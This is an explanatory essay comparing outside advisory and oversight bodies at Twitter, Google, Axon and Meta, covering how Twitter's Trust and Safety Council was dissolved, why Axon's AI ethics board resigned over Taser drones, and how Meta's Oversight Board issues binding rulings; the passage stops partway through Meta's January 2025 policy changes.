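# Twitter's Trust and Safety Council compared with AI ethics boards and Meta's Oversight Board

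## What an advisory council can and cannot do: Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was a group of outside organisations that advised Twitter, now called X, on user safety. Twitter launched it in February 2016 and ended it by email on 12 December 2022. Other technology companies have also set up groups of outsiders to advise them or review their decisions. Google announced an outside body for artificial intelligence in 2019. Nine members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, resigned in June 2022. Meta's Oversight Board still rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

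Members of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council could offer advice, and the company could end the council whenever it liked. The same two questions, what a body may do and who can end it, apply to AI ethics boards and Meta's Oversight Board, but the answers are usually less clear.

### Advice and binding decisions

Trust and safety is the work an online company does to prevent abuse, exploitation and other harm to its users. Content moderation, one part of that work, is deciding which posts and accounts to leave up, limit or remove. Twitter itself was responsible for both. When the council closed, Quartz distinguished it from the staff trust and safety team, which Yoel Roth had led until he resigned. That team drafted Twitter's rules and worked out how to apply them to hundreds of millions of tweets a day. The shared name probably added to the confusion when angry users later mistook the council's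 members for employees.

The difference between advice and a binding decision matters when the body and the company disagree. A binding decision is one the company has committed in advance to carry out, so if the body rules that a post should go back up, the company restores it even if managers wanted it down. Managers can reject an advisory body's recommendations, though the advice may leave them better informed. A company can also keep the final say but accept a limited obligation. This can be a duty to consult, which means asking the body before it decides or announces something, or a duty to reply, which means answering each recommendation in public and saying what it will do.

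Twitter's council had no binding power. According to *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022), its members were volunteers who had no decision-making authority and did not review disputes over specific content. Twitter's announcement of the council's founding did not commit the company to consult it or reply to its advice.

### From the launch to the reorganisation

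In that announcement, Twitter named more than 40 organisations and experts from 13 regions as the first members. Twitter said it wanted to draw on their expertise "more efficiently and quickly" as it developed products, policies and programmes. Members joined because Twitter asked them to. The anti-bullying group Cybersmile wrote in *Forming a New Trust & Safety Council with Twitter* (2016) that it was pleased to be invited.

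Patricia Cartes, the employee whose job was to form the council, told O'Brien and Ortutay that the company wanted a global outlook and experts who could say how a new policy or product might affect their own communities. Such advice is useful because a rule on threats drafted in San Francisco can work badly in a country whose languages and politics the drafters do not know. A local organisation may notice the problem if it sees the draft in time.

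The first objections were about the council's membership and transparency. In *New 'Trust and Safety Council' Is Twitter Version of 1984's Ministry*, the libertarian magazine Reason complained that virtually none of the members were free speech organisations, and suggested adding the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the Foundation for Individual Rights. The comparison with Orwell was overblown, because the council could not remove tweets. The point about membership was fair, since a company that consults mostly anti-abuse groups will hear mostly about abuse. It applied less to the later council, which included the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

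openDemocracy's *Just another 'black box'* put the worry about secrecy in its title, and its author was troubled by a growing willingness to treat internet companies as censors or arbiters of behaviour. The secrecy charge has aged better than the Orwell comparison. Twitter itself admitted in 2019 that it had not done enough to share its work with outside groups. Without a public record of what the council advised and what the company did about it, outsiders had little to judge the arrangement by.

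In August 2019, some council members complained to Twitter's leadership in a letter that WIRED obtained and published. According to Engadget's *Twitter's Trust and Safety advisors say the company isn't listening*, they wrote that they had received "no advance heads-up of Twitter's policy or product changes". They found it "embarrassing" that journalists were calling them about changes they had never heard of. Some had waited months for replies. They asked to meet Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, to discuss what the council was for.

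The letter was about Twitter's failure to keep consulting the council before it acted. This was worse than rejecting the council's advice, which any advisory body has to expect sometimes. The members were still listed on Twitter's website, and reporters still treated them as if they knew about the company's plans. Twitter lost most of the council's usefulness while still getting credit for having one.

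Later that year, Twitter's *Strengthening our Trust and Safety Council* reported feedback that the council needed a wider membership and deeper conversations, and announced a reorganisation. From 2020, the council would have four standing groups, each covering one kind of harm, plus temporary working groups that could include outside organisations. When the council was disbanded, Axios' *Twitter disbands Trust and Safety Council* listed its subjects as online safety and harassment, the sexual exploitation of children, suicide and mental health, digital and other human rights, and dehumanisation.

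The council grew to around 100 organisations, and Silicon Republic (2022) credited it with helping to advise on features such as Safety Mode, a tool that temporarily blocks accounts sending abusive replies. But the reorganisation only partly addressed the complaint in the letter, because Twitter told members to expect more communication but did not commit to telling them about changes before they became public.

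### The last weeks

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. The next day he tweeted that the company would form a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" and would make no major content decisions and reinstate no accounts until the council met. Wagner, Roof and Hammond (2022) pointed out in *New Twitter owner Elon Musk says a council with 'widely diverse viewpoints'* that Twitter already had a group of outside experts advising it on moderation.

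Early in November Musk repeated the promise to civil rights leaders in a closed meeting and invited them all to join the new body. They heard nothing more about it, according to Birnbaum (2022) in *'Musk either changed his mind or lied'*. On the weekend of 19 and 20 November Musk reinstated Donald Trump's account based on a poll he ran on Twitter. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism and sat on the existing council, said it was reconsidering its membership.

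In a tweet on 22 November, quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk blames political activists for lying about Twitter's moderation council*, Musk wrote that a coalition of activist groups had agreed not to starve Twitter of advertising revenue if he accepted the council, and "They broke the deal." Whichever version is right, the owner's promise to the public lasted about three weeks, and nobody could enforce it.

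Meanwhile, Twitter repeatedly rescheduled meetings with its existing council and had not consulted the full group since the change of owner, according to sixteen former members in CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022). In NetFamilyNews' *Where did my Twitter go* (2022), Anne Collier, a member since 2016, called the silence unprecedented.

On 8 December Collier resigned together with Eirliani Abdul Rahman and Lesley Podesta, withdrawing the endorsement that even advisers without power give a company by serving. In *Members of Twitter's Trust & Safety Council Resign in Protest*, Abdul Rahman and Collier cited research by the Anti-Defamation League and the Center for Countering Digital Hate that found slurs against Black Americans up 202 percent and slurs against gay men up 58 percent since the takeover. They also objected to the return of banned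 accounts and to a plan to rely more on automated moderation. Collier added that she could no longer stay "in tacit support of what Twitter has become".

That same day, O'Brien and Ortutay reported, Twitter confirmed a meeting with the council and promised an "open conversation and Q&A" with staff, including Ella Irwin, the new head of trust and safety.

The abuse began almost at once. Collier wrote in NetFamilyNews that a user with a million followers said the three belonged in jail, and that Musk retweeted this to his 122 million followers. He replied "Indeed. Shame on them!" to another user who wrote that they should not be able to walk away. Within 48 hours, threats were arriving by email and on other platforms. Musk also tweeted that it was "a crime that they refused to take action on child exploitation for years!"

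Musk told Dorsey that "almost no one was working" on child safety before he took over Twitter (Business Insider, 2022). On 9 December, Dorsey replied, "this is false." According to Fortune (2023), he told Musk to publish all his emails if he wanted to check, and Musk stood by the claim.

Their quarrel was about the company's record, but the council's members had a simpler defence. The sixteen wrote that they had no say in how Twitter fought illegal content or how much it invested in doing so. They could advise on the subject, and one of the council's groups did. Abdul Rahman, a survivor of child sexual abuse who campaigns against it, had served on that group. The accused therefore included people who had volunteered to help with the problem but had no budget, staff or authority to fix it.

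On Monday 12 December, some remaining members emailed Twitter to demand that it stop misrepresenting their role, because the false accusations were "endangering current and former Council members". Less than an hour before the meeting due that evening, Twitter dissolved the council in a three-paragraph email signed "Twitter". The company wrote that it was reconsidering how to bring outside views into its product and policy work and that the council was "not the best structure to do this". It said it would stay in touch through "bilateral or small group meetings" and regional contacts, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2022), which received the email as a council member.

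The sixteen replied in a statement dated 14 December. They condemned the council's abrupt end and Twitter's part in spreading falsehoods about them, which they said had destroyed the trust members needed to advise staff candidly. They had asked Twitter to correct the record, but it had closed the council instead.

### Has X set up a successor?

X Corp. has apparently not replaced the Trust and Safety Council. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, records the company's confirmation that it had not replaced the council with another advisory body of outside experts on user safety. The company's answers covered the period to the end of May 2023. *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026), a letter to British MPs from April 2026, describes a board, internal safety and legal teams and a compliance function, and names no outside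 advisory body. This omission is only weak evidence, because the MPs had asked about internal governance.

X still has some contact with outside groups. X (2025) included a section on consulting stakeholders in its August 2025 risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* notes that X still refers to cooperation with civil society. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, the British media regulator, that it would work with experts on its system for reporting illegal content, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). Civil society groups had complained that X did not follow up on such reports, and Ofcom (2026) thanked them for helping it scrutinise the platforms. Some of the expertise that Twitter once received voluntarily now reaches X through Ofcom, which has legal powers.

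One outside group did come back, the "client council" of advertisers that Twitter had long run. Musk met it once, in November 2022, then dropped it because he disliked the questions about moderation. His new chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced its return in August 2023. Unlike the safety organisations, advertisers had revenue to withhold. They had supplied about 90 percent of the company's revenue, as Pringle (2023) points out in *Linda Yaccarino celebrates her first public victory as X CEO*, and about half of that had gone.

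The effect on users of losing the safety council is hard to measure. eSafety found that the median time Twitter took to respond to reports of hateful conduct rose by 20 percent for tweets and 75 percent for direct messages after the takeover. But the company also cut its trust and safety staff by 30 percent by the end of May 2023, and that alone could explain the slower responses.

### Did the new owner kill a working body?

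Musk appears to have ended a Trust and Safety Council that was working, at least in part. The council had more than doubled in size since 2016 and had advised on new features. The timing of its end and the silence that began with the takeover are consistent with this account. So is the treatment of the advertisers' council, which suggests that Musk had little patience for organised outside advice in general.

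The theory that Twitter had neglected the council since 2019, and that Musk only formally closed it, does not explain the ending well. Twitter had enlarged and restructured the council, which a company does not usually do when it has lost interest in its advisers. Staff were also still arranging a meeting four days before the end. Collier's word "unprecedented" is hard to reconcile with a council that had gone quiet for three years, even allowing for the members who had waited months for replies in 2019. The letter is still good evidence of neglect, which Musk did not cause. The arrangement may have depended on Cartes, who had resigned in 2018, but the dates alone cannot prove this.

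The council ended when it did because Twitter had a new owner, but the 2019 letter shows why it was so easy to end. Under both Dorsey and Musk, members heard from Twitter only when someone inside chose to contact them. In 2019 too few people did, and the company repaired some of the damage. After the takeover, many of those people were gone. X Corp. told eSafety that its public policy staff had fallen from 68 to 15 by the end of May 2023. Senior staff had assured the council that they wanted to keep working with it, but someone above them decided otherwise.

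The council could warn Twitter, which was useful as long as someone at the company wanted to listen, but it could not block the company's decisions. Alex Holmes, a member until the end, insisted that it was never "a governing body or decision making". Cartes said that the dissolution meant "there's no more checks and balances", but calling the council a check overstates its power.

### The price of a light form

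Twitter's council had no charter that bound the company, no money of its own and no legal existence apart from the company. Twitter ended it with one email, which drew some bad press but broke no contract, and nobody had standing to object. A written charter alone would probably not have saved the council from an owner who dropped a public promise within weeks. To outlast a hostile owner, a body needs either something the owner cannot take back, such as money already paid to a separate legal entity, or members the company cannot do without.

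A purely advisory council still has advantages. It is quick to set up because the company only has to send invitations. It can include a hundred organisations, each commenting on what it knows, whereas a panel that has to agree on rulings needs to be far smaller. Members can also speak more candidly, since they can tell a product team that a draft is dangerous without writing a public judgment. Companies still use such councils. Spotify has a safety advisory council whose feedback informs its high-level policies, and it updated the published list of members in June 2026. An advisory council may be enough for a company that wants early warnings from many countries, provided the company does not present it as oversight.

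Because nothing guarantees that such a council will last, its members have to watch for signs of failure themselves. The best early sign is learning from a journalist about a change in their own subject. One slow reply means little, but several launches without notice mean that the company has stopped using the council's advice. Postponed meetings are a more serious sign when the people who used to arrange them have left. If the company announces a new body for the same work without mentioning the old one, members should ask at once which of the two it intends to keep. If executives let the public blame members for decisions the members never made, the company has already stopped being candid, and the members' safety may be at risk too.

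A member who sees these signs can do little except resign. While Musk was still negotiating to buy Twitter, Abdul Rahman wrote down the thresholds at which she would leave, including the return of banned accounts that had incited violence.

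## Choosing members and making the company ask first: Google's council and Axon's board

Twitter chose its own advisers and never promised to consult them before it acted. Google also chose its own advisers on artificial intelligence in 2019, and its choices led to the council's collapse before it met. Axon let members of its AI ethics board help choose other members, and promised in writing to bring risky products to the board early. That arrangement worked for about four years, until Axon's chief executive announced a Taser-armed drone for schools.

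### Nine days at Google

On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, introduced the eight members of the company's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to meet four times that year and advise on hard cases under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

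Most of the eight members were academics, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Two others drew most of the criticism. Kay Coles James was president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a drone and automation company with business in energy and defence.

Time reported that hundreds of Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on gay and transgender people. A council on fairness would have had to discuss how Google's systems treat those groups, so the signers were challenging her fitness for the job as well as her politics.

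The objection to Gibbens was about military work. A staff revolt had forced Google out of a military contract the year before, and the AI Principles came out of that dispute. According to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019), one of the questions the council was to consider was whether to work on military uses of AI. Acquisti withdrew within days, writing on Twitter that the council was not the right forum for him.

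There is a decent case for a politically mixed panel, because people of every political view use Google's products and a council made up only of people its staff admire would tell the company little about what everyone else will object to. But Google appointed only one obvious American conservative, so the argument over whether conservatives belonged on the council became an argument about her record.

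On 4 April, Google ended the council, writing that "in the current environment" it could not work as intended. Google had announced the council without giving any criteria for choosing members or any way to challenge or replace one. Dropping James would have given Google's staff a veto over its outside advisers, while keeping her might have led more members to follow Acquisti. A company that publishes its criteria and takes objections before it confirms anyone can lose a candidate without having to disband the council.

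### Who should pick the members?

Axon also chose its first members itself, with some advice from people who had already joined. After that, according to the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the first members suggested new ones and the existing board ratified them. By 2019 the board was working on a regular nomination process, partly because some members worried about the board perpetuating itself.

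A company that picks every member can start quickly, but it has to defend each choice as its own. If members pick their successors, the company will find it harder to replace them with friendlier people, though members will tend to choose people they already know. Nomination by outside groups gives members backing independent of the company, but it is slower, and the groups may refuse to nominate anyone.

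When Axon set up its board, most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In April 2018 about 40 organisations, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to the new board that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred people from the most heavily policed communities. By 2022 one of the foundation's lawyers, Jennifer Lynch, was on the board.

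Axon offered members up to $15,000 a year, with $5,000 as an annual payment and $10,000 for attending two full meetings. Some members gave away or declined the meeting fees. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, toward the cost of staffing the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a member of the board and later its chair. Critics could fairly say these payments made the board dependent on Axon, but the board still opposed the company in public.

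Axon's method looks better than Google's for a new body. The company can choose a small first group and then give that group a say over every later appointment. Reserving some seats for outside groups to fill would be better still, because neither company gave the people most affected by its products any right to choose a member.

### What the duty to consult achieved

Axon's operating principles required the company to consult its board, though the board's role remained advisory. When Axon was considering a new AI application or police technology with substantial ethical risks, it had to give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons. It also had to discuss ethically troubling products with the board before launching them.

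Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended the two-day meetings. Under the non-disclosure agreements, members could see products still in development and speak about them once Axon made them public. At first the company followed its principles so thoroughly that its presentations took up much of the meetings. After members complained, Axon sent briefings in advance and timed the meetings to fit its development schedule.

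The board's biggest success was its work on face recognition. Members considered three possible uses on body cameras: identifying a driver without a licence, finding missing people, and spotting people on a "most wanted" list. In June 2019 they concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras. It performed poorly when the camera moved or the light was bad, and it made more mistakes with people of colour, women and the young. A false match from a wanted list could also lead an officer to expect a confrontation with an innocent person.

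The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Smith wrote that Axon would not sell it on body cameras "at this time", wording that Tech.co's *Police Body Cam Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* called "a bit unsettling". The board's advice was also conditional, since it meant to return to the question if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well across groups.

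Axon had told the board that none of its staff were then working on face matching for a product, so the company had no such work to abandon. But it gave up possible sales, because police agencies wanted the feature. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also credited the board with Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data and its support for laws on number plate readers. This is the members' own account, but Axon's promise on face recognition was public and lasted six years.

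### A year on the Taser drone

In 2021, Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the review that followed, which took more than a year.

With Axon's agreement, the board considered only the use it found most persuasive, against an armed person whom police cannot safely approach. The Taser then in use reached 25 feet at most, so officers in that position often used guns. A flying Taser might replace the gun in some of those cases.

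Members designed a pilot and then voted on whether Axon should run it, assuming that Axon would put all of the pilot's safeguards in place. A human would decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon. Local legislators would have to authorise the programme. Police would publish video of each use, and Axon would be able to disable the product if a customer misused it.

Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers lead police to use more force overall. Only three of the studies addressed cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, use of force rose 10 percent after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns. Force later decreased after Axon changed its training. In a British study, officers used force 23 percent more often on shifts with Tasers, but the researchers had not assigned the weapons at random.

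In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards were strong enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority doubted that police would follow the safeguards. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another. A successful pilot would probably lead to sales well beyond the careful agencies that had tested it.

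Both sides took the benefits seriously, and Axon had given them the time and research they asked for. The duty to consult had worked well up to this point.

### The announcement

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones for schools. The board had voted less than three weeks earlier, and its members had not yet explained their reasons to the company. "Now is the time to make this technology a reality", Smith wrote on Twitter (Barrett, 2022). The drones would sit in ceiling housings like smoke detectors until a remote pilot launched them, and the school's cameras would help the pilot find a gunman.

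The board had discussed schools briefly but had never evaluated that use or proposed safeguards for it. Members learned of the plan only that week. They asked Smith to hold back, then wrote a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman called the idea "crackpot" because drones cannot fly through closed doors. Mass shooters also often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser.

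Smith had a case for making the announcement. He said he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police, who had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He argued that if he waited another six months, people would forget the pain and think mostly about what could go wrong. Axon had not launched a product, he would keep consulting the board, and the final decision was his. Axon had also tweeted the board's dissent soon after its own announcement, which Smith took as proof that "our board is not a whitewash". He denied trying to profit from the shooting.

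Publishing the dissent counts in Smith's favour. His argument about timing is weaker, because a few weeks of review would not have delayed any rescue. As Friedman pointed out, Axon's own best estimate was that a product was a couple of years away.

Whether Axon broke its promise depends partly on the wording. The principles required a discussion before Axon launched a product, and Smith could truthfully say he had launched nothing. But Axon had also promised the board a chance to discuss risky technology while the company was still considering it. Smith gave the board a few days' warning of an announcement he had already decided to make, which did not meet that promise. The members had good reason to call it a breach, though a clause that mentioned public announcements would have left less room for dispute.

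### Nine resignations

Nine members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but had now lost faith in the company as a responsible partner. Smith replied that they had left before Axon had a chance to address their technical questions.

Accounts differ on the board's size and the number of resignations. The board's 2019 report lists 11 members, and the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports eight resignations. The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* reports that nine of 12 members resigned, which matches the 12 votes in May and the nine names on the resignation statement.

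Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned must have voted for it. That member had been willing to let police test the weapon but could not accept the way Axon announced it for schools. This supports the members' claim that they were not leaving simply because they had lost an argument about drones.

Axon paused the project in response to the resignations. Three-quarters of its small board had left at once, which had far more impact than the three resignations from Twitter's much larger council. The departures also led the board to disband soon afterwards.

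### What the resignations achieved

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. By January 2023, when the former members published their report, Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to win acceptance for the idea. In April 2023, Axon described armed robotics as an "early concept" that it still meant to explore. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

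The former members' report was probably the most useful result of the resignations. Axon had already agreed that the board would publish one, but by 2023 The Markup could no longer find the board's earlier reports on the company's website. Because the Policing Project published the former members' report, other companies and police forces can still read the proposed safeguards and the arguments on both sides. Under the non-disclosure agreements, the report could include only those product details that Axon had already made public.

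Axon had set up a successor, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. Its members are academics and community leaders, and it advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon called the council independent, but in 2023 an Axon executive vice president led it, and neither its reports nor its operating principles were on the company's website. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) still lists it as an advisory board that helps with product reviews and training.

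Axon apparently still does not sell a Taser drone. In September 2023 it said it had none for sale and that interest was highest in public safety, where a drone might save officers and members of the public. Smith's shareholder letter in the 2026 report covers new products but doesn't mention an armed drone, which is weak evidence that little has changed. The resignations may have helped move Axon away from schools, but the idea also had serious practical problems, and a lack of demand could have had the same effect.

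### Face recognition comes back

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Up to 50 officers wore them, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. The software looked for about 7,000 people, of whom 6,341 had police flags such as "violent or assaultive" and 724 had serious criminal warrants. Officers received no alerts in the field, and trained staff reviewed possible matches later.

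In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial early research and "not a launch". He argued that the technology had become much more accurate, that human reviewers would check every match, and that Axon needed real-world evidence to find out which safeguards work. He also wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the successor council, but did not say what the council had advised or when.

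Friedman wanted Axon to disclose the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy, and he wanted local legislators to debate the technology before police used it. He did not object to a pilot as such, but said in an Associated Press report carried by the Daily Herald that Axon and the police were "just going ahead".

The trial closely resembled the "most wanted" case that the old board had considered in 2019. Axon was entitled to reopen the question, because the board's advice had always depended on the state of the technology. But the board had expected to judge whether its conditions had been met, and it no longer existed. The 2019 advice had called for equal performance across groups. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, which left that condition in doubt.

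The Edmonton Police Commission reviewed the plan for the trial in September 2025 and did not object. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial, and warned that her office had not approved it. According to Biometric Update, the police replied that the rules required them to submit the assessment but not to wait for an answer.

A fault then stopped the matching for a week, and police asked for three more weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), the researcher Kate Robertson called the trial probably the highest-risk algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. The commission's chair rejected her view that it had no legal basis and said the police would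 report on the trial before going further.

Face recognition on Axon's cameras seems to have still been in trials in late 2026. When Axon (2026) announced its newest camera on 24 October, it advertised 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and a lens for scanning driving licences, but did not mention face recognition. The camera will have room for new AI features, so Axon might be able to add face matching later without new hardware.

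The resignations quickly led to a pause and left a public record, but they also removed the people best placed to question the Edmonton trial from inside. Those members might not have stopped it by staying, since Smith had already shown he would go ahead over the board's objections. Members thinking of resigning should consider what will happen to their earlier advice after they leave. They can make that advice more likely to last by publishing the conditions for changing it and naming someone outside the company to judge whether the company has met them.

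### Signs that consultation is failing

The clearest sign that a company isn't really consulting its advisers is that it announces a plan before they have reviewed it. A company may tell them a few days before the announcement and call that consultation, but by then it has usually prepared the publicity and will find it embarrassing to stop. Members should ask whether their advice could still change the decision. A written duty to consult should therefore cover public announcements and field trials as well as product launches, and set a minimum period for review.

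Members should also worry when a company proposes a new use for a product they have already examined. Axon's board spent a year on drones for armed standoffs and then heard Smith propose them for schools, where the surveillance and the people at risk would be different. The board had chosen to study only one use, which was sensible but left the others unreviewed. It is safer to record which uses the body has reviewed and to require a new consultation for any other.

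A single late briefing does not prove much. In its first year, Axon's board learned about one product shortly before the meeting where it was due to discuss it. Members complained, and Axon started briefing them earlier. In 2022, members complained before the drone announcement, but Smith went ahead with it.

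## Binding power and protected money: Meta's Oversight Board

Members of Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a post, whereas members of Axon's AI ethics board could only object or resign when the chief executive went ahead without them. Meta must also respond publicly to the Oversight Board's policy advice within 60 days, and it cannot take back money it has already set aside for the board's work.

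Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised the idea of the Board in April 2018, when he imagined "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court" for Facebook, according to Lawfare. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and was still operating in September 2026. By then Meta had changed major speech rules without consulting the Board and had discussed ending its funding.

### The trust, the company and the members

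Meta created the Oversight Board Trust in October 2019 under a Delaware law that allows a trust to serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Business Law Today (2019) noted that Delaware law also lets a founder divide duties among trustees to suit that purpose. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has paid in. The trust owns a separate limited liability company that employs the Board's staff and contracts with its members, so that company, not Meta, pays the members.

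The Oversight Board's charter (2023) allows for 11 to 40 members, and the Board had 21 at its fifth anniversary. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. Meta picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other original members with them. Since then, a committee of members has found candidates, the whole Board has voted on them, and the trustees have formally appointed them. Only the trustees can remove a member early, and only for breaking the code of conduct, not because of a ruling.

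Meta has more control over the trustees. Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta appoints three to six individual trustees, who each earn at least $200,000 a year, and a trust company or bank to hold the money. Meta can tell an individual trustee to resign without giving a reason, either in the last six months of a term or in the first twelve months of a renewed one. The twelve-month period was apparently six months until an amendment in December 2025. Renewed terms last three years, so Meta can now do this during half of each renewed term.

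Trustees have no say in cases, so this power doesn't directly affect the rulings. But they help approve the Board's budget and ask Meta for more money, and a trustee who hopes to stay has a reason not to press the company too hard.

### From an appeal to a ruling

Most appeals come from users whose posts Meta removed or who reported posts that Meta left up. They must first go through Meta's appeals process. If Meta stands by its decision on an eligible post, the user has 15 days to appeal to the Board and explain why Meta was wrong. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult. The Board can decline any appeal or referral.

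Under the June 2025 bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members picks the cases by majority vote, looking for those most likely to guide later decisions. Staff assign each standard case to a panel of five members, including at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. The Board keeps the panel members' names secret for their safety.

The panel reads the user's statement, the history of the case and Meta's reasons for its decision. It can consult outside experts and ask Meta for more information. Meta may refuse for legal, privacy or technical reasons, or because it thinks the panel does not reasonably need the material. The last ground is a weakness because it lets Meta decide what the people reviewing its decision need to see.

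After the panel votes and writes a draft, all members can comment on it, and a majority of the Board can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to publish its ruling within 90 days of announcing the case. Urgent cases take at most 30 days. If Meta has already admitted a mistake and reversed its decision, the Board can issue a shorter summary decision.

### Orders about posts, advice about rules

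Once the Board publishes a ruling, Meta has seven days to carry it out, unless doing so could break the law. Meta also looks for identical posts in a similar context and acts on them if it has the technical capacity. The Board's binding power goes no further than this and does not cover WhatsApp, private messages, Marketplace listings or decisions about intellectual property.

Even this power depends mostly on Meta keeping its word. Meta promises in the charter to implement rulings promptly, but in the trust agreement it says only that it "intend[s] to follow" them. The Board says Meta has kept its promise so far.

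The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or systems, either alongside a ruling or in a policy advisory opinion that Meta has requested. Meta can decline, but it must reply within 60 days, which creates a public record of a kind that Twitter's council did not leave. When a Board panel found that Meta had wrongly removed posts about abortion, the Board asked the company to publish the data it uses to check the accuracy of its rules on violent speech. Meta has not provided the data, and because the request is on record, anyone can ask why.

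Recommendations can also reach far more people than rulings. After a case about an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei", Meta agreed to allow the phrase as political speech during the protests. Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 percent across the same pages, groups and accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

### What does 75 percent mean?

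The Board has published more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, out of millions of requests, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Even with only two million requests, that would be about one decision per 10,000. The 200 probably include summary decisions, in which Meta had already reversed itself. Since an ordinary user has almost no chance of a hearing, the Board is better understood as a court for test cases. Most of its effect has to come through its recommendations.

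In its five-year report, the Board wrote that Meta had implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. Engadget described the same figure more cautiously, as the share to which Meta had responded with "at least some changes". The Oversight Board (2024) home page, still online in September 2026, listed 60 percent of more than 250 recommendations as "implemented or in progress". The smaller total suggests that this count is older. But including recommendations still in progress should produce a higher share, so the Board may also have changed how it counts.

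Meta's own half-yearly report, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations as of 31 December 2025. This is good evidence that Meta keeps its duty to reply, but the figure doesn't show how many recommendations it agreed to follow.

A count of recommendations adopted "in whole or part" can include changes that are incomplete or that the Board has been unable to assess. The Board asked Meta to explain what confidence level its automated systems must reach before they remove a post without human review. Meta added some information to its website but did not fully meet the request. In June 2025 Meta reported that it had created a framework for judging its work during elections, as the Board had recommended, but the Board had not yet seen it in use and couldn't assess whether it worked.

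Other changes were substantial. The Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Harmful posts could stay up for weeks while awaiting this review. Meta worked on the backlog and reported that, for 90 percent of the reviews created in the first half of 2023, resolution time fell by 96 percent compared with the previous half-year. The Board's data team measured the effect of another recommendation, on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta had removed more posts over this word than over any other. After Meta relaxed the rule, the team found that the daily number of posts that used the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent.

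Counting accepted recommendations gives the cross-check repairs the same weight as a new paragraph on a help page. A company could accept ten small requests, refuse the one that would expose its error rates, and report a success rate of 91 percent. It might also have made some of the changes without being asked. A list of the refusals and measurements taken before and after the biggest changes would help anyone judging such a body.

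### January 2025

In early January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigration and gender identity.

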